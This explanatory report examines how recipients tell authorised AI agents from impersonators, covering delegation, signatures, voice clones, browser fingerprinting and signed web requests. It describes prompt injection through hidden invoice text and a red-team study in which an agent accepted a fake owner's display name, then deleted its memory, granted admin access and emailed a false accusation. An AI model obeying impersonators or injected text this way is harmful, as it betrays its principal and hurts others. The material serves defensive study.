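# Telling Authorised AI Agents Apart from Impersonators

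## Authorised assistants, impostors and the question a recipient must answer

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions such as sending messages, buying goods or changing records with limited supervision. It acts for a principal, who may be a person or an organisation. An operator, often a technology company, runs the software. The recipient of an agent's request, called the "relying party" in technical standards, has to decide whether to act on it. The decision is hard because an agent writing for its principal and a criminal posing as that principal can produce the same message. Techniques such as cryptographic signatures, credentials and ordinary phone calls help to tell them apart, but each proves less than people tend to assume.

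Take an email in the name of Dana Ruiz, chief executive of a manufacturer. It asks a finance officer to pay €48,000 to a new supplier today. Dana does have an AI assistant, which may pay up to €50,000, but only to suppliers that the company has approved. Four senders could be behind the email:

- Dana herself.
- Dana's assistant, acting within its authority. The amount is under the limit, but this case also requires that the company has already put the new supplier on its approved list.
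- Dana's assistant, misled or overreaching. An invoice may have contained hidden text telling any AI model that read it to pay at once (an attack known as prompt injection), or the assistant may have ignored the rule about approved suppliers.
- An impersonator, with no authority from Dana at all.

The officer should normally pay in the first two cases and refuse in the others. Refusing everything that looks odd would also block payments that Dana wants made.

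### Imitation with permission

Some chief executives now commission AI likenesses of themselves, so a finance officer can no longer treat every such likeness as an attack. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the payments company Klarna, has presented quarterly results through an AI-generated version of himself. According to Quartz, it identified itself as "my AI avatar" before giving the figures. SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, reported in May 2026 that Sam Sidhu of Customers Bank had used an AI clone to deliver his prepared remarks on an earnings call.

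Meta's plan is more ambitious, because its avatar of Mark Zuckerberg would talk with employees. The company was training it on his mannerisms, tone and current thinking about strategy. The project was at an early stage in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The article also mentions that Dara Khosrowshahi, the head of Uber, said his employees had built an AI clone of him. So a likeness made by someone other than the executive is not necessarily the work of a criminal.

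For a payment request, though, avatars matter less than personal agents, which can send the email as well as supply the voice. OpenAI and Meta both launched one in September 2026. *Introducing dots* presents OpenAI's agents, called dots, as "an extension of you". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication, in which his dot prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. The publication received a genuine payment request written by software.

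Meta's agent, Muse, can connect to and control a user's email and calendar (Albergotti, 2026, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*). It can also fill out forms and, in Meta's words, "negotiate on their behalf" (ABC News, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

At launch, Muse was available only to people aged 18 and over in the US, ABC News reported. Dots have since become much more widely available. OpenAI opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. An administrator has to opt out to prevent this, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, so a company may have agents at work without having made much of a decision to use them.

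No one knows how many chief executives have an assistant like Dana's. *What Mark Zuckerberg's AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example* (Zillman, 2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 senior leaders in four countries. Nearly 70% used AI at work for less than an hour a week, and 28% never used it. But the survey predates Dots and Muse, and an agent that works unattended needs little of an executive's time.

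There is no good evidence that these products tell the people they contact that an agent is writing. The safeguards that the companies advertise are for the user. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can set rules for what a dot may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts. Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) reports that Meta has a second agent, Sentinel, which helps to stop Muse from doing things online that the user has not approved. Neither ABC News's account of Muse nor Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security site's guide based on OpenAI's help pages, mentions a notice to recipients. These omissions are weak evidence that no notice exists, but a recipient would be unwise to count on one. A notice would not help much in Dana's case anyway, because a fraudster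 can also type "sent by Dana's AI assistant", and might well want to, since the line explains away an unfamiliar tone.

### Four questions

It helps to split the finance officer's problem into parts that different evidence can answer:

1. Which software sent this?
2. For whom does it act?
3. Does its authority cover this act?
4. Does the principal want this act now?

The answers for Dana's email differ by sender.

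| Actual sender | Which software? | For whom? | Does its authority cover the payment? | Does Dana want it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | An ordinary mail program | Dana, in person | She needs no delegated authority, though company rules still bind her | Yes |
| Assistant within its authority | Dana's assistant | Dana | Yes, if the supplier is on the approved list | Probably |
| Assistant misled or overreaching | Dana's assistant | Dana | No, if the supplier is not on the list; otherwise possibly yes | Perhaps not |
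| Impersonator | Anything | The fraudster | No | No |

A recipient who confirms only that the request came from Dana's real assistant has ruled out an impersonator and Dana herself as the sender. The assistant may still have gone wrong, and the answers to the identity questions are the same for a misled assistant as for a sound one.

The first three questions follow the literature fairly closely. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) says that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific action. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, separates the company that runs an agent from the particular agent making the request. Loosemore also asks how the recipient can stop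 the agent, inspect what happened and correct mistakes.

Whether the principal wants the act now is a separate question from whether the assistant has authority, because people grant authority in advance and in general terms. Suppose Dana's assistant receives an approved supplier's invoice for €48,000 twice and pays it twice. Both payments fall within the assistant's authority, but Dana wants only one. Conversely, Dana may want to pay a supplier the company has not yet approved. Her assistant has no authority to request that payment, even if it reports her wishes accurately, so Dana would have to take it up with the finance department herself.

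Only the principal can say what she wants now, but asking her about every payment would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. As a compromise, Loosemore proposes setting limits on the action itself and requiring a fresh "are you sure?" from the principal before anything unusual or irreversible. A first payment to a new supplier, due the same day, would seem to be both.

### Acting for someone and logging in as them

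Authentication means checking who or what a sender is, so it deals with the software and its principal. Authorisation means deciding what an identified sender may do. The finance officer may be certain that a message came from Dana's assistant but have no idea whether the assistant may pay this supplier. South and colleagues add a third concept, auditability, which means that all parties can inspect the claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them.

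In delegation, Dana gives her assistant limited authority while it remains identifiable as distinct from her. Letting the assistant use her login is easier, and it is common. Since 2 December 2026, a dot has been able to sign in to supported websites with its user's saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. Xcelcor's guide describes some sensible protections. With the password manager 1Password, for instance, the AI model never sees the password. OpenAI also says that users must take over for the most sensitive steps, such as transferring money.

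These protections limit what the agent does with the login, but they don't show the website what the user has allowed. Loosemore advises organisations to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action. Some agents that run in the cloud can identify themselves by signing their requests. Other agents work inside the user's own browser or phone, so the service may receive the same cookies, account name and device signals as it would from the user.

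South and colleagues give a medical example of how things can go wrong even without an impostor. A physician's authorised AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that do not mention its limitations. The portal treats it as a physician and opens all the patient's records, including a video assessment with a specialist's voice recording. The agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis from the written records and attaches a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. The portal had no way to know that it was dealing with an agent, or that the agent couldn't process video.

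Telling the agent privately what it may do has a similar weakness. Dana can instruct her assistant to pay only approved suppliers, but this works only if the assistant follows the instruction, and the finance officer never sees it. South and colleagues call such controls one-sided. If the finance department has a trustworthy statement of the limit, it can enforce the limit itself, even if hidden text has misled the assistant. The researchers do not think this needs entirely new technology. People already let a calendar application read their appointments without giving it full access to their account, and the same methods could communicate an agent's permissions.

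Delegation also matters when no human reads the request. In another of their examples, a hospital's agent submits a patient's treatment details to an insurer's agent. If the two can't verify each other, a malicious agent can pose as the hospital and file fraudulent claims. The insurer's agent may also reject valid claims because it can't confirm that they are authentic.

All of this works only with agents that declare themselves. Loosemore warns that many may not, and advises organisations to prepare for both possibilities. A missing credential is therefore not proof of fraud, and Dana's own emails probably carry no credential either.

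### What a digital signature shows

A trustworthy statement of Dana's limits needs something a forger cannot produce, usually a digital signature. Digital signatures rely on two matching numbers, called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. She shares the public key freely, and anyone who has it can check her signatures but cannot use it to make new ones.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows how signing works. In this example, Dana's public key is the pair (33, 3) and her private key is 7. She wants to sign the amount 48,000.

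1. Dana reduces the message to a short fingerprint. Here the fingerprint is the remainder after division by 33. Since 48,000 = 1,454 × 33 + 18, the fingerprint is 18.
2. She raises 18 to the power of her private key, 7, which gives 612,220,032, and again takes the remainder after division by 33. The result, 6, is her signature.
3. She sends the amount, 48,000, together with the signature, 6.
4. The finance officer raises 6 to the power 3, using the public key. That gives 216, and 216 = 6 × 33 + 18, so the remainder is 18.
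5. The officer works out the fingerprint of the amount received, which is also 18. The numbers match and the signature passes.

If a fraudster changes the amount to 84,000 in transit, the new amount's fingerprint is 15, but the signature still yields 18, so the check fails. The method works because raising a number to the power 7 and then to the power 3 is the same as raising it to the power 21, and dividing the result by 33 always leaves the same remainder as dividing the original number by 33.

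Anyone can break this toy example by splitting 33 into 3 × 11 and calculating the private key from those factors. Real RSA keys typically use numbers of 600 digits or more, which makes the same calculation impractical. The fingerprint is also too crude, because 48,033 leaves the same remainder of 18, so Dana's signature would fit that amount too. Real systems use a hash function, which condenses a message of any length so that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same result.

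A passed check shows that someone in control of the private key signed this exact message, but it does not identify the signer. An impersonator can generate a key pair in a moment, attach the name Dana Ruiz to the public key and sign the payment request with the private key. The signature will pass because the check does not verify the name attached to the key.

Linking the key to a person or company also requires someone the recipient already trusts to vouch for the connection. The manufacturer's IT department might list Dana's public key in the staff directory, or an outside certificate authority might check her identity and sign a statement that ties the key to her name. South and colleagues would accept a link to an email account, a stronger form of digital identity or a workplace user account, though these differ considerably in strength. A link to an email account, for example, is weak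 evidence of identity once a thief controls the account.

If Dana's assistant signs with Dana's own private key, the finance officer can't tell the two apart, just as with a shared login. It is better for the assistant to have its own key pair. Dana then signs a credential, a statement that names the assistant's public key and limits its authority to payments of up to €50,000, to approved suppliers only, until a given date. The assistant signs each payment request with its own private key and attaches the credential.

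The finance officer, or more likely the payment software, now checks Dana's signature on the credential and the assistant's signature on the request, and compares the request with the limits. An impersonator who has neither private key fails the signature checks. If the assistant itself requests €48,000 for a supplier who is not on the approved list, both signatures pass, but the comparison with the limits stops the payment. When the assistant requests payment again for the invoice it received twice, all three checks pass and the supplier is paid a second time.

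## Recognising a sender by name, voice, style or behaviour

If Dana's email is unsigned, the finance officer has to judge it by the name at the top, whether the wording sounds like Dana, and perhaps the voice in an attached message. AI agents and websites use similar cues. An agent may take orders from any account that displays its owner's name, and a website may study how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. An impersonator can copy most of these cues, though some take more work than others.

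### Cloned voices

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, cite a February 2024 CNN report about a finance worker who trusted the face and voice of a "chief financial officer" on a video call and paid out $25 million. The officer was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person.

Imitating a voice costs very little. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes the automated calls of January 2024 that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary. The man who made the audio received $150. He used ElevenLabs, which sells instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

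The researchers used the same company's service to clone the voices of 220 ordinary speakers from only two short recordings each. They then played pairs of clips to 304 people, without mentioning AI, and asked whether both clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener said "same" 83% of the time. For two real clips of one speaker the figure was 100%, and for two different people with similar voices it was 11%. Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

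*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that whether a voice is artificial and whose voice it sounds like are separate questions. The finance officer needs to know whether the speaker is acting with Dana's authority, and neither question settles that, because a criminal's clone is made to sound like Dana and she may have approved the use of an artificial voice.

Clones were less convincing in a larger experiment. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected nearly 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of responses, compared with 26% for recordings of two different people and 69% for two real recordings of the same person made on different occasions. Because people's voices vary this much between occasions, an officer who rejected every call in which Dana sounded a little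 unlike herself would often reject the real Dana.

Recording conditions probably explain much of the gap between the two experiments. When Tang and Groh took both clips from a single recording, the share of "same" answers rose to 91%. Barrington and colleagues' speakers all recorded themselves through one web application, whereas the public figures were recorded in various interviews and podcasts. A call from Dana's phone at an airport is more like the interviews and podcasts.

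Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. Even in the experiment with public figures, they could name the person in only about a fifth of trials. The finance officer may have worked with Dana for years, and Tang and Groh cite earlier research in which familiarity made listeners better at matching voices, but familiarity is not dependable protection. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 listening studies, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one study, participants heard a cloned voice of a university professor they knew and recognised the clone correctly in only 37% of cases.

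Gohsen and colleagues also tested whether distraction makes cloned voices harder to detect. Thirty people listened to real and cloned newsreaders while doing a simple memory task, which did not generally reduce their accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for busy finance staff, but a memory task in a laboratory is a poor substitute for the pressure of an urgent payment request from a chief executive.

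People also seem to be losing confidence in real voices. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged single clips, about half of them real. Compared with a similar game in 2021, accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The researchers attribute this to growing scepticism. Part of the fall may instead come from the clips themselves, since two of the three collections that supplied the real ones are newer than the 2021 game, and their clips may sound odder. Accuracy on fakes also varied between generations of software. Players caught about three quarters of the fakes from some older types of system, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to buy.

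A much smaller experiment helps to explain why listeners go wrong. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 scam-call openings to 22 people, who correctly sorted only 37.5% of them into human and AI. The exact figure deserves little weight because the sample was small and included only two AI voices and two human speakers. None of the voices imitated a known person. Participants said they relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "ums" and hesitations into the scripts for the human and AI speakers, so these could not help listeners tell them apart.

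Training seems to help listeners only a little, if at all. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip. They scored 67% in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds scored 71%. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but left them no better at telling which voices were real.

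Software detects generated voices better than people do. Müller and Choong's own detector was right 94.5% of the time, but only about 84% of the time on two of the newer families of voice generator. They also warn that detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar systems. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports a very small commercial-style test. Of 15 clones that said something different from the genuine recording, the detector rated two as less than 20% likely to be fake. It classified all four genuine recordings correctly.

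A detector might therefore give useful warning of a cloned voice, but even a perfect one would also flag an AI version of Dana's voice that she had authorised.

### When genuine requests look machine-written too

Dana's request arrived as text, which gives the officer even less to go on than a voice. There is less experimental evidence on text, but Gohsen and colleagues write that people often do little better than chance at spotting fakes in text, voice or video. Even if the officer could tell when a message looks machine-written, they would still have to decide how suspicious that should make them.

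How strongly a machine-written style suggests fraud depends mostly on how many honest people use AI to write. As an illustration, suppose a company receives 1,000 payment requests, of which 2 are fraudulent and 998 genuine. Before considering style, the chance that any given request is fraudulent is 0.2%. Suppose also that 95% of fraudulent requests look machine-written, which is an average of 1.9 of the 2. The table compares a company where few genuine requests look machine-written with one where most do.

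| | 2% of genuine requests look machine-written | 80% of genuine requests look machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests with that look | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Genuine requests with that look | About 20 | About 798 |
| Chance that a request with that look is fraudulent | 1.9 ÷ 21.9 = 8.7% | 1.9 ÷ 800.3 = 0.24% |

When machine-written requests are rare, a machine-written look raises the chance that a message is fraudulent more than fortyfold. The officer would investigate about 22 such messages and probably catch both frauds. Once most staff have assistants, the same look raises the chance only from 0.2% to 0.24%, and the officer would have to investigate 800 messages to catch the same two frauds.

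A machine-written look is useful evidence of fraud only if it is much more common among frauds than among genuine requests. The ratio is 95 to 2, or about 48, when machine writing is rare among genuine requests, but falls to 95 to 80, or about 1.2, when it is common. Better detection of AI text would not make the method reliable, because the detector would correctly identify most of those 798 genuine messages as written by software, which had permission to write them.

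A listener's suspicion that a voice is fake is also weak evidence of fraud. In Müller and Choong's 2026 game, listeners called 71.2% of the fake clips fake, but also 35.9% of the real ones. They were therefore about twice as likely to call a clip fake if it was fake than if it was real, compared with about 2.7 times as likely in 2021. If 0.2% of voice requests were fraudulent, and every fraudster but nobody else used a voice clone, a listener's suspicion would raise the chance of fraud to about 0.4%. The increase would be smaller if authorised agents also used voice clones.

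An officer can't rely on a message sounding human, because fraudsters choose how they write. On these numbers, in the company where 80% of genuine requests look machine-written, a request that doesn't has only a 0.05% chance of being fraudulent. But if typing the email by hand made fraud more likely to succeed, the share of fraudulent requests that look machine-written would soon fall below 95%.

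Style can still give the officer a reason to ask questions, such as when an assistant that has always included an invoice number leaves it out. But a fraudster who has seen a few of its messages can include one too, and Dana's real assistant may omit it after a software update.

### An agent that accepted its owner's name

AI agents that receive messages have to decide whose instructions to follow. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how agents make this decision, among many other things, in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up several agents in a live laboratory and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them.

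The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat channels, files, memory and other tools. Each had its own virtual machine, and the team gave them email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Each had an owner, the person with authority over it. A researcher named Chris owned an agent called Ash.

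A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because every Discord account has a user ID that stays the same when the display name changes, and Ash noticed that the ID was still the researcher's.

Next, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash, still using the name "Chris". Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or to the suspicions it had recorded. It treated the display name and the tone of the messages as sufficient evidence of ownership, without any further check. On the false Chris's orders, it then:

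- complied with a request to shut down the system;
- deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of its dealings with people;
- changed its own name and gave the attacker administrative access.

The same agent caught the impersonator once and obeyed them shortly afterwards. It probably caught the first attempt because an account that had just gone by another name was now calling itself Chris. In the new channel, the agent had no earlier identity to compare with the new one. To recognise Chris reliably, it would have needed a record of Chris's real user ID in every conversation. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting that ID in the agent's standing instructions. They call this a partial remedy, since it works only on Discord, and an agent that also answers email and other channels needs something equally stable in each.

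Anyone sending an email can choose the name that appears beside it, so "Dana Ruiz" in the sender field is about as informative as "Chris" on Discord. An officer who has caught one impostor may also fail to connect a new message from a different address with the earlier attempt.

The experiment was designed to find weaknesses, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. One success was enough to show that a weakness existed, and it came after several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed. The team had also ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, which say that its agents are not meant to deal with several users and should not be open to untrusted people on channels like Discord. A commercial assistant with fewer powers and a fixed record of its owner's account might well have resisted the attack.

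But the method worked again after the two weeks were over. Another researcher used it to pose as Chris and told Ash that a named person was planning serious harm. Ash sent the accusation to its full mailing list and beyond. Checking the sender would not have helped the recipients, because Ash really had sent the email.

Two other agents in the laboratory, Doug and Mira, seemed to do better. A researcher emailed them from his own address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that a thief had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate. They checked by asking Andy on Discord, who replied that he was still himself.

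The agents reached the right answer by an unreliable method. If a thief had taken over Andy's Discord account, the thief would have given the same reply. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on the same account. They also left a genuine owner no way to re-establish his identity. When the researcher offered other proof of identity, Doug objected that the researcher would be choosing what counted as proof. That is a reasonable objection to an impostor, but the real Andy would have faced it too if he had lost his accounts. The agents needed a way to reach Andy that did not depend on the disputed accounts, as the finance officer would if Dana's email account were under suspicion.

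### Websites that fingerprint their visitors

When an assistant buys something or fills in a form online, the website can collect a fingerprint, a combination of technical details and habits that differs enough between visitors to tell them apart. Three studies from 2026 found clear evidence that fingerprints can pick out AI agents in the conditions they tested.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. They sent seven agents there about 1,000 times each: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Fifty-six students did the same tasks. The site recorded the timing of keystrokes, scrolling and mouse movements, as well as browser details such as screen size and fonts.

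The agents could be recognised by how they used the page. All of them made the mouse pointer jump to what they were about to click instead of moving it there smoothly. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted in whole blocks of text. Browser Use pressed keys one by one, but only about five milliseconds apart. Human typing was far slower and less regular.

A classifier then labelled each session as the work of a particular agent or a human. The researchers scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false matches. The classifier scored about 0.82 using browser details alone, 0.999 using behaviour alone, and 1 using both.

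Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, identified visitors from the technical signals in a single visit rather than from behaviour. They collected 1,383 visits by six AI agents, older automation tools and themselves. One signal was the list of encryption methods that a browser offers when it opens a secure connection. Used alone, it identified the visitor correctly only 45% of the time, partly because a person's browser may offer the same list when an agent is using it. Accuracy was 60% with internet addresses alone, 93% with browser details alone and 99.3% with all three combined.

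In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined technical and behavioural signals. They ran six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents produced nearly identical network traffic, and a classifier given only the details of the encrypted connection never identified Gemini correctly. Mouse movements and keystrokes separated the three agents completely.

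| Study | AI agents | Human comparison | Signals | Result with signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 56 students | Browser details, typing, scrolling, mouse | F1 of 1.00 |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 | The researchers' own visits | Internet address, encryption methods, browser details | 99.3% accuracy |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 | 30 people | Request timing, encrypted connection, request details, behaviour | 100% accuracy |

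These scores would probably be lower on a real website. The classifiers chose from a short list of visitors they had been trained on, and Wang and colleagues say that theirs cannot identify a new agent by name. When they tested it on a task that was not in its training data, the F1 score fell as low as 0.63 with behaviour alone. Adding browser details raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97.

The perfect score also rests on few human visits. Wang and colleagues recorded 546 sessions by people and kept about 109 of them for testing. Making no mistakes in 109 sessions is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.7%. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 human visitors a day would mistake about 2,700 of them for agents. The real rate could be far lower, but the study is too small to establish that, and its participants were students, who are not typical of all internet users.

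Another difficulty is that recognition takes time. Kang and colleagues' combined classifier reached an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests to the website. Wang and colleagues' classifier needed about a minute of activity to approach its best performance. Both are fast enough to stop a purchase at the checkout, but not to decide which page to show a visitor on arrival.

Existing defences were much weaker. When Wang and colleagues turned on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The exception, Manus, is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself more openly than the others did.

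### What a fingerprint leaves out

Even if a supplier's website recognises ChatGPT Agent with complete certainty, the supplier still doesn't know whom the agent serves, because Dana and a fraudster can both subscribe to ChatGPT. In the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels, because it ran on OpenAI's computers. Those values reveal nothing about Dana. The more uniform a product is, the easier it is to recognise and the less its fingerprint reveals about any particular customer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier would treat two agents with identical back ends and the same way of making decisions as one system.

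Agents that run on the user's own computer reveal more. Wang and colleagues found that these agents' browser fingerprints largely reflected the machine they ran on, so a website might notice that a visit seems to come from Dana's usual laptop. This is some evidence that the visit is connected with her, but a thief using the laptop would produce the same fingerprint.

A visitor who behaves like a human may still be dishonest. A criminal who has stolen Dana's password and types it in by hand will move the mouse just as other people do. A website that blocks agents and admits humans will turn away her authorised assistant and let the criminal in.

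Evasion makes recognition harder, but it is currently difficult to do well because a website needs to find only one inconsistency in an agent's disguise. Several agents offer a "stealth" mode meant to hide automation, and Fayolle and colleagues found that these modes often made the agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI, for example, identified itself as an older version of its browser, but other details revealed the real version. Its stealth mode also reported a permission setting that does not exist in ordinary browsers.

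But some signs that give an agent away are easy to remove. When Wang and colleagues asked agents to type their forum posts instead of pasting them, Claude switched to pressing individual keys. It still typed too fast for a human, with less than a thousandth of a second between keystrokes, but a developer could add realistic delays. When OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, they got past every defence that Fayolle and colleagues tested, including puzzles meant to admit only humans, though the researchers could still tell these agents apart by their fingerprints.

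None of the three studies tested its classifier against an opponent who had studied it and was trying to evade it. Kang and colleagues argue that copying a human at every level would be costly, but they left the experiment for future work. A fraudster who stood to gain €48,000 might accept that cost. Ordinary updates to an agent could also make its fingerprint out of date, so a website would need to keep collecting new examples of every agent it wanted to recognise.

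A website that tries to recognise agents by their behaviour has to watch people too, since it cannot tell in advance which visitors are agents. Typing rhythms and mouse movements can help identify a person. Kang and colleagues cite a study of more than 150,000 people over two years, which found that a user loses 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new browsing session. A website that records such behaviour to find Dana's assistant may also become able to recognise Dana herself, along with customers who have never used an agent. A signed request could identify the assistant without this observation, if its operator is willing to sign.

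## Signed web requests and agent registries

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for giving AI agents IDs that others can check, compared these IDs to aircraft tail numbers. Each ID would contain a unique identifier and attributes such as the agent's safety documents, a record of past incidents or the name of the company running the agent.

The researchers wanted a separate ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session, because two sessions with the same product can behave very differently. If hidden text in an invoice had misled Dana's assistant, the finance department could report that session's ID. The operator could then stop the session without cutting off other customers.

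Chan and colleagues consider three attacks on agent IDs: altering a genuine ID in transit, forging an ID in a trusted author's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. An encrypted connection prevents the first, and a signature on the ID exposes the second. But anyone can copy a signed ID and attach it to another agent, so the ID must also be tied to each message that its own agent sends.

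They recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and wanted agents without IDs to keep some access. Dana's assistant moves large sums and contacts people.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth ties an agent's identity to each web request by signing the request. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. The group's draft of 1 September 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is by engineers at Cloudflare and Google and is still work in progress. Few agents sign their requests so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that ChatGPT Agent was the only one of 30 to do so.

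The scheme covers web requests and not email, so suppose that Dana's assistant submits the €48,000 payment through the finance department's website.

1. The assistant's operator creates a key pair and puts the public key in a key directory, a small file at a standard address on the operator's own website.
2. The assistant prepares its request and signs parts of it with the private key. It also adds a header (a labelled line that travels with a web request) called Signature-Agent, which says where to find the directory.
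3. The finance website fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks out the key that the request specifies.
4. The website checks that the signature has not expired. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and uses the public key to test the signature.

A minimal request might look like this, with the key identifier and signature shortened and one long header split over several lines:

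```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: finance.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig")
    ;created=1796378400
    ;expires=1796382000
    ;keyid="hT4v..."
    ;tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:Qm81...:

{"supplier": "Harlow Castings", "amount_eur": 48000}
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `POST /payments HTTP/1.1` | The method, POST, submits data. The path, /payments, is the part of the website that receives it. HTTP/1.1 is the version of the web's request format. |
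| `Host` | The website that the request is for |
| `Signature-Agent` | The operator's website, where the key directory is. The label "sig" connects this header to the next two. |
| `Signature-Input`, in brackets | The parts that the assistant signed: the host, which the standard calls @authority, and the Signature-Agent address |
| `created` and `expires` | 10:00 and 11:00 UTC on 4 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
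| `keyid` | A hash of the public key, which identifies the right key in the directory |
| `tag` | A marker that this is a Web Bot Auth signature and not one made for another purpose |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |
| Last line | The payment instruction, known as the body of the request |

The assistant has signed only a short text containing the host, the Signature-Agent address and the details in Signature-Input. The signature does not cover the supplier or the amount.

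The website must also look up the key and the address in the Signature-Agent header as a pair, as Meunier and Major require. Suppose that a fraudster runs fraud.example, and the finance website has stored that site's public key from an earlier visit. The fraudster signs a request with the matching private key but writes assistant.example in the Signature-Agent header. If the website searches its stored keys by identifier alone, it will find the fraudster's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to Dana's operator. The operator could not detect this, because the website would never have consulted the operator's directory.

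At an IETF meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland raised the concern that anyone can put someone else's public key on their own website. Copying a public key doesn't let a fraudster sign anything. The current draft also requires the signature to cover the Signature-Agent address, so the fraudster can't change that address on the key owner's requests either.

### Replaying a signature

Someone who obtains a copy of the request above can attach its signature to a different request. Encryption normally hides web requests from outsiders, but a company that relays the website's traffic would see them, and a carelessly stored log might expose them. A thief who finds the request at 10:05 has until 11:00 to send finance.example any request they like. They could change the amount to €480,000 and the supplier to a company they control. If the website also lets the assistant add approved suppliers,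 they could add that company first. The signature would pass each time because it covers only the destination and the operator's address.

Signing more of the request leaves the thief with fewer options.

| What the signature covers, besides the operator's address | What a thief can do with it before it expires |
|---|---|
| Host | Send any request to finance.example |
| Host and method | Submit any data to any part of finance.example that accepts POST requests |
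| Host, method and path | Submit any payment instruction to /payments |
| Host, method, path and body digest | Resend the same payment instruction |

To protect the body, the assistant calculates its hash, puts the result in a header called Content-Digest and signs that header. The brackets in Signature-Input would then contain:

```
"@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig"
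```

The finance website calculates the hash of the body it received and compares it with the hash in the Content-Digest header. If a thief has changed 48,000 to 480,000, the hashes will differ. If the thief also changes the header to match, the signature check will fail. The path does not include anything after a question mark in the web address, so an assistant that puts payment details there must sign them too.

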